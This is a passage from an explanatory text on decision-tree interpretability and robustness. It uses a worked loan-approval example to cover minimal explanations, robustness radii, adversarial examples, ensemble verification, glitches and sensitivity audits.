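Unlike the simplified production rules discussed earlier, these clauses make exactly the same decisions as the tree, but more than one clause can now apply to the same applicant. Cara satisfies both clauses, which is harmless because both approve her. Overlapping refusals need more care, because a sufficient reason for a refusal doesn't tell the applicant how to reverse it. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 50 and two years in the job satisfies all three shortened refusal rules. If the bank mentions only the debt ratio of 35 or more, the applicant might reduce it to 30,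 apply again and get another refusal.

The simplified form can classify some cases with missing information that the original tree cannot. If an applicant leaves income blank, the original tree stops at the root. But it would refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 50, and approve one with a debt ratio of 10 and six years in the job, whatever their income. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the feature values at random in their four data sets and used trees with at most three tests per path. By checking whether the remaining values were sufficient to determine the result, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following the path until it reached a missing value.

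McTavish and colleagues compute the simplified form with a method from the 1950s that can take exponentially long, which makes it impractical for some trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev ran it on a 45-node tree they had designed to be a hard case, and stopped it before it finished, after almost 42 hours. But McTavish and colleagues expect the method to be efficient for trees with few leaves. A bank that needs only one reason per applicant can use the drop-and-check procedure instead.

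### Does redundancy make trees less interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not be called interpretable. They worry that a physician who reads an explanation with unnecessary conditions might miss the symptoms that matter. In their view, trees deserve their reputation for interpretability because a program can quickly compute rigorous explanations for them, not because the paths themselves are good explanations.

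A defender of trees can accept the theorems but reject the conclusion, because a path with unnecessary conditions is still accurate. It lists the tests that the tree applied, and those tests guarantee the decision. Removing the unnecessary ones takes a fraction of a second. McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, take roughly this position. They regard redundancy as a problem with how a tree's logic is presented and describe their simplified form as still interpretable.

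The two sides mean different things by an explanation. A path shows how the tree reached its decision, while a minimal reason states what was enough to guarantee that decision. The defenders are right under the definition of transparency used here, which is that a person can follow how the model decides. But people usually want an explanation to tell them what mattered, and a path can mislead them about that.

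Removing the unnecessary conditions also takes more work than reading a single path. In the earlier tree with 1,024 leaves, an applicant needs only ten comparisons to follow her path. To find out which of the ten conditions were necessary, she has to drop each one in turn and compare the remaining conditions with every leaf that gives the other decision. If half of the leaves lead to approval, that could take about 5,000 checks. A program can do this almost instantly, but the applicant then has to rely on the program or check its work.

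### What a minimal reason implies about robustness

A minimal sufficient reason guarantees that the prediction will stay the same whatever values the omitted features take. If an applicant has a debt ratio below 20 and at least 5 years in the job, the bank will approve the loan even if her income falls from 30 to nothing or rises to 100. Her debt ratio and years in the job can change too, as long as both literals stay true. Dropping the income literal from rule 4 makes the region with guaranteed approval two and a half times as large as the leaf box.

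This explains why only one of the two applicants with incomes of 41 in the previous section would keep the loan if their incomes fell to 39. That applicant also satisfies the reason "debt ratio below 20, at least 5 years in the job", while the other satisfies no such second reason.

A minimal reason tells you nothing, however, about how close the remaining features are to their thresholds. Suppose two applicants both have an income of 30 and qualify through their debt ratios and years in the job:

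| Debt ratio | Years in the job | Scaled distance to debt threshold | Scaled distance to years threshold | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The two approvals have the same minimal reason, but one radius is fifteen times the other. A one-point rise in debt ratio would turn the first approval into a refusal. Shorter reasons are not necessarily safer. The reason "debt ratio 35 or more" has only one literal, but an applicant refused with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 36 would be approved after paying off a little debt.

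If you know the applicant's values as well as the reason, you can work out a minimum for the radius. The decision cannot change until at least one feature in the reason crosses its threshold, so the radius is at least the distance to the nearest of those thresholds. It may be larger, because another reason may still support the same decision. For example, suppose an applicant has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 18 and six years in the job. Her debt ratio and years are both 0.02 from their thresholds, so the reason based on them guarantees a radius of only 0.02. But she also satisfies "income at least 40, debt ratio below 35", which guarantees 0.05. Her radius is exactly 0.05, so someone who had only the first reason would underestimate it by more than half. Computing the radius exactly requires taking the whole tree into account.

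## How a small change in the input flips the decision

The loan tree uses three features, so its five leaf boxes fit together into a block with income, debt ratio and years in the job along its edges. If an applicant's values change but stay inside one box, the decision stays the same. The decision can change only at a face where two boxes meet, and any change is directly between approval and refusal, with no borderline zone.

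Many faces separate boxes with the same decision. For instance, the root test puts a wall across the block at an income of 40. On both sides of the wall, the tree refuses applicants with a debt ratio of 35 or more and approves those with a debt ratio below 20 and at least 5 years in the job. Only the remaining 17% of the wall separates approvals from refusals.

On that 17%, a small change in income can flip the decision, because crossing the wall at 40 sends the applicant to a different subtree. At an income of 40, the bank accepts any debt ratio below 35 and ignores years in the job. Just below 40, the debt limit drops to 20 and the bank also considers years in the job.

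The flat boxes also make trees awkward to attack. To fool a neural network, an attacker can calculate which tiny change to the input would push the output fastest in the wrong direction, make that change and repeat. In a tree, almost every tiny change leaves the output unchanged, so the calculation gives no direction to follow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) nevertheless showed experimentally, in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, that trees are easy to fool too. They note that people might believe trees are more robust than neural networks because this calculation fails on them and because they are sometimes interpretable.

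### Three approvals under one rule

The bank approves three applicants under rule 1 because each has an income of at least 40 and a debt ratio below 35. The feature ranges are the same as before, so a change of 1 in income or debt ratio counts as 0.01, and a change of one year in the job counts as 0.02.

| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Years in the job | Distance to nearest threshold on the path | Robustness radius |
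|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 40.2 | 30 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Eva | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Finn | 41 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Dan earns 40,200 a year. If he earned just over 200 less, rule 3 would apply and the bank would refuse him, because his debt ratio of 30 is too high for an income below 40,000.

Finn is also close to the income threshold, but crossing it would not cost him the loan, because he would then qualify under rule 4. To get a refusal, he would have to end up in one of three boxes:

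- Rule 2: his debt ratio rises from 10 to 35, a change of 0.25.
- Rule 3: his income falls below 40 and his debt ratio rises to 20, changes of 0.01 and 0.10.
- Rule 5: his income falls below 40 and his years in the job fall below 5, changes of 0.01 and 0.10.

Under the largest-change distance, only the biggest change in each line counts, so the boxes are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10 away. The radius is the smallest of these, 0.10. For Eva, both routes that involve income require a change of at least 0.30, so her nearest refusal is under rule 2, at 0.25.

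If the bank explains each decision by giving the rule that fired, all three applicants receive the same explanation, even though Eva's radius is 125 times Dan's. Removing unnecessary conditions would not change this, because every condition in rule 1 is necessary.

### The first attack on a single tree

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, described what they believed was the first algorithm for making adversarial examples for decision trees. It uses the structure of the tree directly:

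1. Find the leaf that the case reaches.
2. Go back up one test and search the other branch for a leaf with a different class. If there is none, go up another test and search again.
3. Change the features tested on the way to that leaf so that the case ends up there.

Dan's last test was "debt ratio below 35", and its other branch leads to a refusal. The attack therefore raises his debt ratio from 30 to 35, a change of 0.05. This flips the decision, but the change is 25 times as large as he needs. For Finn, the attack also raises the debt ratio to 35, a change of 0.25 when 0.10 would do. For Eva, it happens to find the smallest change. The attack looks for a leaf that is nearby in the tree diagram, but that leaf may be far away in the input space. The refusal nearest to Dan in the input space is on the opposite side of the root.

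Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not minimise the size of the change, but they found that it altered only a very small proportion of the features. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The total change across all the pixels averaged 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on a neural network and two other kinds of model. An attack that changes only a few pixels scores low on this measure, even if it changes them completely. Under the largest-change distance, turning a single pixel from black to white would count as 1, the largest change possible.

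An attacker may not need access to a decision tree to fool it. When Papernot and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted pixel values, their decision tree misclassified 87% of the altered images.

### How small the changes are in practice

Chen and colleagues measured the average change needed to flip the decisions of ordinary trees on three small data sets. Two are medical and the third, ionosphere, classifies radar signals. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, used 100 test cases or the whole test set, and attacked only the cases that the tree had classified correctly. They also trained robust trees, which a later section covers. The figures here are for the ordinary ones:

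| | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 8 | 34 |
| Training cases | 546 | 614 | 281 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.2% | 74.7% | 92.9% |
| Smallest flipping change (exact method) | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| Change found from outputs alone | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| Change found by Papernot's attack | 0.368 | 0.206 | 0.113 |

The exact method describes the tree as a set of constraints and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest change that satisfies them, so its averages are of true robustness radii. On the bank's scales, the diabetes figure of 0.060 would mean that income could change by 6 thousand, debt ratio by 6 points and years in the job by 3, all at once. Moshkovitz and colleagues reported somewhat higher averages for breast cancer and diabetes, but of the same order of magnitude.

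The output-only attack uses only the tree's decisions, not its structure. It picks a direction in which to change the input, finds how far the input must move before the decision flips, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. Suppose an attacker knows that the bank would refuse Dan if his income fell by $10,000. The attacker tries a fall of $5,000, then $2,500, and keeps halving the interval that contains the flip. After ten tries, the attacker knows the threshold to within about $10. The changes this attack found were only 8% to 14% larger than the smallest possible.

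So an attacker who can submit unlimited altered cases gains little from reading the tree, at least for finding small changes on these data sets. A loan applicant usually can't apply hundreds of times, so this result applies less to deliberate gaming by borrowers, which a later section discusses.

A successful attack proves only that the radius is no larger than the change it found. If the bank had relied on Papernot's attack to test the diabetes tree, it would have overestimated the average radius by a factor of more than three.

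Averages also leave a lot out. The average radius for Dan, Eva and Finn is 0.117, which hides how small Dan's radius is. The diabetes average omits the quarter of cases that the tree got wrong without any change to the input, because Chen and colleagues attacked only correctly classified cases.

More recent measurements on larger data sets include some much smaller changes, although they are for random forests instead of single trees. As described earlier, Gerlach and colleagues looked for the change at which a forest's adversarial accuracy falls 10% below its ordinary accuracy. They then tuned a new set of forests for both kinds of accuracy and tested them at the sizes they had found. In 2025 they reported:

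| Data set | Size of change | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Adult (census) | 0.0033 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The most striking result is for fraud, where a change that should have reduced a forest's accuracy by about a tenth eliminated almost all of the new forests' accuracy, even though they had been tuned to favor robustness. Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the difference. Many cases may lie at about the same tiny distance from a threshold, so a slight difference between two forests could determine whether those cases flip. The German credit forests lost only 4% of their accuracy at a change four hundred times as large. Some of that contrast may come from units,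 because scaling the features can make a large difference and Gerlach and colleagues do not state how they did it.

### What determines the radius

A decision can change only when a case crosses a threshold on its path, so the share of applicants within 0.01 of such a threshold is an upper limit on the share whose radius is below 0.01. The first share can be larger because it also counts people like Finn, who can cross the nearest threshold without changing the decision.

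A case is more likely to be near a threshold if its path through the tree is longer. Suppose each test divides an evenly spread feature in the middle, so that 2% of the cases that reach it are within 0.01 of its threshold. About 4% of cases are that close to at least one threshold on a path that tests two different features, and about 18% on a path that tests ten. If all ten tests halve the range of the same feature, the leaf box is less than 0.001 wide, and every case in it is within 0.0005 of a face. This could explain why deeper trees seemed easier to flip in Gerlach and colleagues' experiments.

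Ordinary learning algorithms do nothing to avoid thresholds that lie close to data points because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they mostly ignore how far apart the points are. If the bank has records for incomes of 39.9 and 40.1, a threshold of 40 leaves both borrowers only 0.1 away from it. Robust splitting, explained in a later section, takes these distances into account when choosing a test.

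#### Scaling

Suppose one applicant with an income of a million joins the data, and the bank rescales income to run from 0 to 1,000 thousand instead of 0 to 100. Dan's radius falls from 0.002 to 0.0002. Eva's falls from 0.25 to 0.10, because losing 30 of income now counts as only 0.03, which makes rule 3 her nearest refusal. Her radius now equals Finn's, although neither applicant nor the tree has changed. A single extreme value can change radii this way whenever the range of the data sets the scale, so a radius from one data set is hard to compare with a radius from another unless you know what a change of 0.01 means in each.

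#### Measurement error

The radius describes the worst change within a given distance. Errors in recorded data are usually random, so the chance that an error crosses a threshold is what matters to an applicant. Suppose the errors in the bank's income figures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Dan's recorded income then has a 42% chance of falling below 40, in which case the bank refuses him because of the error. Finn's has a 16% chance, but he gets the loan even if that happens. Eva's chance is practically zero.

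If a bank knows roughly how large its errors are, it can do this calculation for any applicant, but standard tree methods don't do it. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) cites evidence that measurement error can distort the predictions of random forests and the apparent importance of their features. It proposes a new method because no known variant of random forests allows for such error.

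#### Yes-or-no features

Coding every feature as 0 or 1 makes the radius almost meaningless. Every threshold is then at 0.5, and under the largest-change distance all the features can change at once, so a change of 0.5 is enough to reach every leaf. In any tree that gives both decisions, every case therefore has a radius of exactly 0.5, whether flipping the decision takes one changed answer or ten.

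Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, took data on re-arrests, credit card defaults and FICO credit risk, and converted all the features to yes-or-no form. For each data set, they collected the trees with a depth of at most 4 whose combined score for errors and size was within 0.01 of the best possible. They then attacked each tree separately, changing at most one feature per case. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

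The structure of small trees makes this result less surprising. The equivalent version of the loan tree from the previous section begins by refusing everyone with a debt ratio of 35 or more. Every approved applicant therefore has a ratio below 35, and raising it to 35 or more is enough to get any of them refused. Hsu and colleagues prove a related result for rule lists, which are trees where one branch of every test leads straight to a decision. When the list is short, an attacker has to change only a few answers to send a case to an early rule that gives the wrong decision. They conclude that a rule list is unlikely to be robust when the two classes are about equally common.

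These attacks can require large changes in a person's circumstances. Eva would have to raise her debt ratio from 10 to 35 to change her answer to "below 35?", while somebody with a ratio of 34.9 would have to raise it by only 0.1. Both count as one change once the bank has converted debt ratios to yes-or-no answers. The study therefore shows that decisions often depend on a single answer, but it does not measure how much a person's circumstances would have to change to alter it.

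### The objection that every classifier has a boundary

A defender of trees could argue that this problem is not specific to trees. Any classifier that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between them, and wherever it lies, two people with nearly identical incomes and debts can fall on opposite sides.

Replacing the loan tree's steps with a smoother rule would not necessarily put fewer people at risk of losing approval after a small drop in income. For applicants with at least 5 years in the job, the tree sets a debt limit of 20 for incomes below 40 and 35 for incomes of 40 or more. The bank could instead raise the limit steadily, from 20 at an income of 30 to 35 at an income of 50. The two policies can be compared by counting how many people would lose approval under each if everyone's income fell by 0.2.

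Under the tree, applicants with incomes from 40 to just below 40.2 and debt ratios from 20 to just below 35 would lose approval. They occupy a strip with an area of 0.2 × 15 = 3. Under the smooth policy, the debt limit would fall by 0.15 for each applicant with an income between 30 and 50, so the strip is 20 wide and 0.15 high and also has an area of 3. If applicants are evenly spread, the same number would lose approval under both.

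But the two policies take approval away from different people. Under the smooth policy, everyone who loses approval had a debt ratio within 0.15 of the limit. Under the tree, someone with an income of 40.1 and a debt ratio of 21 was 14 points below the limit and still loses the loan, because a small fall in income lowers the limit by 15 points. That drop is hard to justify unless borrowers become much riskier just below an income of 40.

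Some boundary is unavoidable, but this particular one may still be harmful. That depends on whether realistic cases lie close to it and whether the changes that move them across it should affect the decision.

#### Realistic cases

Applicants' incomes are rarely spread evenly. If the threshold is 40 and few applicants earn between 38 and 42, a small change in income flips the decision for almost nobody, but it flips the decision for many if the threshold falls in the middle of a common salary band. The bank can check this by counting how many of its applicants earn close to the threshold.

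The altered case also has to be possible. Rule 5 would refuse Finn if his 10 years in the job became slightly less than 5. A clerk could record that by mistake, but Finn could not cause it himself, because changing jobs would reset his years to 0, a change of 0.20 instead of 0.10. Yes-or-no coding can produce applicants who could not exist. Changing only Eva's answer to the question "below 35?" would give her a debt ratio that is at least 35 but below 20, and the tree would refuse that altered applicant. Attacks like the one Hsu and colleagues used can include such cases among their successes whenever several yes-or-no features come from the same number.

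Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, argue that this problem is widespread because researchers have borrowed attacks and distance measures from image research, where any pixel can take any value. Their testing tool, AURORA, can round values that should be whole numbers and ensure that a case belongs to exactly one category. It also gives altered cases less weight in the robustness score when they are too far from the original.

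Ruling out impossible values is a clear improvement, but the limit on distance is crude because it doesn't account for how likely a change is or how hard it would be to make. For numerical features, Silva and colleagues set the limit to the sum of the features' medians. If the bank's applicants had a median income of 50, a median debt ratio of 30 and a median of 5 years in the job, the limit on the scaled features would be 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. Losing her entire income would move Eva a distance of 0.7, so that change would still get full weight.

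#### Changes that ought to matter

Suppose a flipped feature records whether someone has missed a loan payment in the past year. A bank may have good reason to change its decision when that answer changes. Hsu and colleagues do not know the correct label for an altered case, so they score it against the original case's label. That makes sense for an image with slight noise, which still shows the same digit. But when a fact about a borrower changes, this scoring can count a sensible change of decision as an error, so some of the 60-point loss in accuracy may not be a failure.

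Dan's case looks more like a real failure, since losing 200 a year probably doesn't make him a much worse risk. To check, the bank could look at borrowers with debt ratios like his and compare how often those with incomes just above 40 and just below 40 repaid. If its records have a gap around 40, as in the earlier example, the bank has no such borrowers to compare.

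## What an open tree lets an auditor check

The simplest way to audit an open model is to read it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known success of this method. In the mid-1990s, researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods learned if-then rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

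The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than those without asthma. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away the kind of patients who had survived only because they were admitted.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers were sure that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because nobody could find out what else needed repair. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing just one weight.

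### What reading catches and what it misses

A rule learner produced the asthma rule, but a path in a tree could contain the same condition, and a doctor could object to it just as easily. Reading a model works well for finding faults like this, where a single condition contradicts something an expert already knows.

An auditor who reads the rules can find only the patterns they contain, however. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more detailed readable model on one of the project's data sets. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the 1990s rule learner had not learned rules about chest pain or heart disease, so an auditor could not have found those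 patterns by reading its rules. The neural network had probably learned them.

An auditor who only reads the rules misses small radii for a different reason. None of the five loan rules looks wrong, yet Dan, whose income is 40.2 thousand, would lose his loan if he earned just over 200 a year less. An auditor who only checks whether each rule makes sense doesn't compare the rules with the figures in Dan's application.

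A reader can at least see that the model contains jumps. In the newer pneumonia model, the risk rose abruptly at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues say they could question such details only because the model was so readable. Every threshold in a tree is a possible jump, and all of them are listed in the rules. But an auditor has to calculate which applicants are close to a jump that matters.

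### Computing the radius exactly

Chen and colleagues give an exact method for a single tree, based on its leaf boxes. Suppose a box B runs from lᵢ to uᵢ along feature i. If the applicant's value xᵢ is inside that interval, the feature doesn't need to change. Otherwise it has to move to the nearer end. Under the largest-change distance, only the biggest of these moves counts:

dist(x, B) = the largest of max(0, lᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − uᵢ) over all features i.

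The robustness radius is then

r*(x) = the smallest dist(x, B) over all leaf boxes B whose decision differs from f(x).

For Dan, who has an income of 40.2, a debt ratio of 30 and two years in the job, the calculation covers the three boxes that lead to refusal:

| Box | Change in income | Change in debt ratio | Change in years | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rule 3 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
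| Rule 5 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The smallest distance is 0.002. This is exact because these three boxes contain every input that the bank would refuse.

An auditor can do the same calculation from the rules. For each refusal rule, the auditor finds the literals that Dan does not satisfy and measures how far he is from the threshold in each. The largest gap is his distance from that rule. A program can keep track of the largest gap as it moves down the tree, so it needs to visit each test and leaf only once, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, where every path has ten tests, the program visits 2,047 nodes.

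The method also works for changes that the largest-change distance describes badly. Chen and colleagues point out that an auditor can replace "within r of x" with any box of possible inputs. Suppose the bank has confirmed Finn's 10 years in the job and knows his income of 41 to within 5 and his debt ratio of 10 to within 2. The auditor checks whether any refusal box overlaps the region with an income from 36 to 46, a debt ratio from 8 to 12 and exactly 10 years in the job. None does, so errors of that size cannot turn Finn's approval into a refusal.

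### Why ensembles are harder to check

Banks often use an ensemble, which adds up scores from many trees. Suppose a bank has 100 trees with five leaves each and approves an applicant if the total score is positive. Each tree is as easy to read as the loan tree, but the decision depends on a combination of 100 leaves, one from each tree. There are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, such combinations.

Many of these combinations are impossible, because no applicant could be in all 100 boxes at once. With few features, so many are impossible that the problem stays manageable. The 100 trees contain 400 tests. If these use only income, debt ratio and years in the job, their thresholds divide the space of inputs into at most about 2.4 million cells, and a computer can check every one. If the same tests were spread evenly over 30 features, there could be about 5 × 10³⁴ cells. Chen and colleagues prove more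 generally that, for a fixed number of features, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of trees and leaves.

With no limit on the number of features, the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove this by turning a famous logic puzzle into an ensemble. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The proof works as follows:

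1. Build one tree for each clause, with a test for each of its three variables.
2. If there are 13 clauses, give a score of −13 to the one leaf in each tree where the clause is false, and a score of 1 to every other leaf.
3. An input that satisfies all the clauses gets a total of 13. If even one clause is false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1.

The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So it can be hard to find out whether an ensemble would ever approve anyone, let alone how close a given applicant is to the nearest approved input. With a single tree, an auditor only has to look for a leaf marked "approve".

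An auditor can rewrite any ensemble as a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The radius would then be easy to compute relative to the size of the tree, but the tree could have 5¹⁰⁰ leaves. A single tree is easy to check because it already lists every region with its decision, and the list is short enough to go through.

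#### Checking ensembles in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real ensembles can be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact radius for an ensemble with an optimisation program like the one used on single trees in the previous section. The search can be very slow, and it was still running after a day on one 1,000-tree model they had trained to resist attacks.

Chen and colleagues offer a faster method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the radius instead of its exact value. To test a distance r, the method discards every leaf whose box is more than r away from the case. It then picks the least favourable remaining leaf in each tree and adds up their scores, without checking whether any single input could reach all of them. If this total leaves the decision unchanged, no change of size r or less can flip it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the method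 can repeat the test after merging the trees into small groups and ruling out combinations of leaves within each group that no input could reach.

In 2019 they compared the methods on boosted ensembles, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They also included an attack that uses only the model's outputs, like the one described in the previous section. The figures are averages per case:

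| Data set | Exact radius | Time for exact radius | Guaranteed minimum | Time for minimum | Change found from outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s | 0.064 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.6 s | 0.152 |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s | 0.027 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s | 0.015 |

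(The exact HIGGS figures come from 50 cases, the others from 500.)

The last column shows that the output-only attack found changes at most 14% larger than necessary on single trees, but about 35 times as large as necessary on the web spam ensemble. An auditor without access to the model, who could only submit test cases, would have concluded that the ensemble was far more robust than it was.

Exact checking still takes a lot of computing time. In 2025 experiments by Gerlach and colleagues, that time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made their search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

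#### Comparison with neural networks

Computing the radius is also NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In theory, then, a large ensemble is as hard to check as a network, and only a single tree is clearly easier. In practice, Gerlach and colleagues write that exact checks are generally possible for tree models, despite the computation required, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

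A model that is easier to check may still be less robust. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured how much 100 correctly classified images had to change before each model got them wrong. A boosted ensemble and a random forest needed the smallest changes under all four distance measures, although their error rates were only 0.25% and 0.20%, about the same as the neural network's. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because they could compute exact distances for the trees but had to estimate the network's with an attack that may have missed smaller changes. But the trees also did worse than simpler models whose distances were exact, so this difference in method does not explain the whole result.

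### Faults that don't depend on one applicant

The radius applies to one case at a time. Recent work also searches the whole input space for faults, including regions with no test case nearby.

#### Glitches

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Any cut-off separates people with nearly equal grades, but here the decision also changes back as the grade rises, which is much harder to defend. They call this a glitch. Formally, it consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x in the middle, where the output at x is either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. Its magnitude is

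min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (distance from x⁻ to x⁺),

where f is now the model's numerical output. Sharper oscillations have larger magnitudes.

A model has no glitches if raising a feature can only move the output in one direction. The loan tree meets this condition, but this is hard to see in its original rules because rule 4 approves people with an income *below* 40. It is easier to see in the shortened approval rules, which set only minimum incomes, maximum debt ratios and a minimum number of years in the job. An auditor can therefore prove from these rules that, for every possible applicant, a higher income, a lower debt ratio or more years in the job never turns an approval into a rejection.

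A single tree that tests the same feature twice can have a glitch, but an auditor would see it in the rules, for instance as an approval for incomes "at least 40 and below 41" with refusals on either side. In an ensemble, a glitch can arise from the sum of many scores, none of which looks odd alone. Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches in ensembles is NP-complete even if no tree has more than four tests on a path.

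They searched 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees and found a glitch in at least one feature of every model, although they set a low bar for how sharp the oscillation had to be. In a third of the models, the search for the largest glitch ran out of time after 5,000 seconds. In one breast cancer model, as a feature describing dents in the outline of cells rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. But the example also sets the standard error of the cells' radius to −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no real patient could have these values, and this fault in the model might never affect anyone.

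Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches are better evidence of a fault than small radii. They examined flips around sampled test cases and counted a flip as "anticipated" if the training data nearby also contained cases with different labels. For one diabetes model, 349 of 352 flips were anticipated, and there were only 15 glitches. The argument is weaker for other models. In one trained on web spam, none of the 461 flips was anticipated, but the search found no glitches around the test cases. An auditor who looked only for glitches there would have missed hundreds of suspicious flips.

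#### Sensitivity

A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get different decisions. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check ensembles for this. Their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, show two loan applicants of the same age and gender who spend 55,000 and 50,000. The model approves one and refuses the other, both with high confidence. If the features are protected ones, such as gender or race, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment.

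An auditor can check whether a single tree is sensitive to a feature by comparing each approval leaf with each refusal leaf. For instance, the tree is sensitive to years in the job if two such leaves overlap in both income and debt ratio. The loan tree has six pairs to compare, and only rules 4 and 5 overlap in both. Years in the job can therefore decide the outcome only for applicants with an income below 40 and a debt ratio below 20. A tree that never tests gender cannot be sensitive to it, but it may still use a feature that correlates with gender, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case.

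The problem is much harder for ensembles. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard even if every tree contains just one test. The paper's method still handles ensembles of up to 800 trees with a depth of 8. It also searches for pairs close to the data, because earlier methods often found examples unlike any real case.

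One pair shows that a model is sensitive, but not how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore count the regions of the input space that belong to such a pair. The loan tree's thresholds create twelve regions, and years in the job matter in two of them. Naik and colleagues estimated these counts, with a guaranteed margin of error, on 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The count fell when they trained models with a penalty on complexity. But the count treats a region that contains thousands of applicants the same as one that contains nobody.

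### What a certificate covers

A calculated radius is a narrow certificate. Finn's certificate guarantees that the tree's decision stays the same if his recorded values change by less than 0.10 under the largest-change distance. It doesn't cover an applicant whose debt ratio is 19 instead of 10, or show that approving Finn was the right decision.

Certifying a whole test sample gives an auditor the model's robust accuracy on that sample, but a slightly different sample could give a different result. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with one small tree and two similar samples of ten cases. The tree classifies nine cases correctly in each sample, but its robust accuracy is 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because more cases in the second happen to lie near a boundary.

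Resilience has been proposed as a stricter measure than robustness. A model is resilient on a case if it is robust there and its decision is also stable at every neighbouring input that might have been sampled instead. In the example, resilience is 0.4 for both samples.

The method for measuring resilience first analyses the model without any test data to find a region where no allowed change can flip the decision, then checks whether each case's whole neighbourhood lies inside that region. The loan tree is simple enough to analyse by hand. For changes of up to 0.01, the unstable region is a layer 0.01 thick on each side of every boundary between approval and refusal, and it fills 2.4% of the space of possible inputs. For changes of up to 0.05, it fills 12%. For ensembles, the exact region is usually too complicated to compute, so the method finds a smaller region that is certainly stable,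 and the resulting figure may understate resilience but cannot overstate it.

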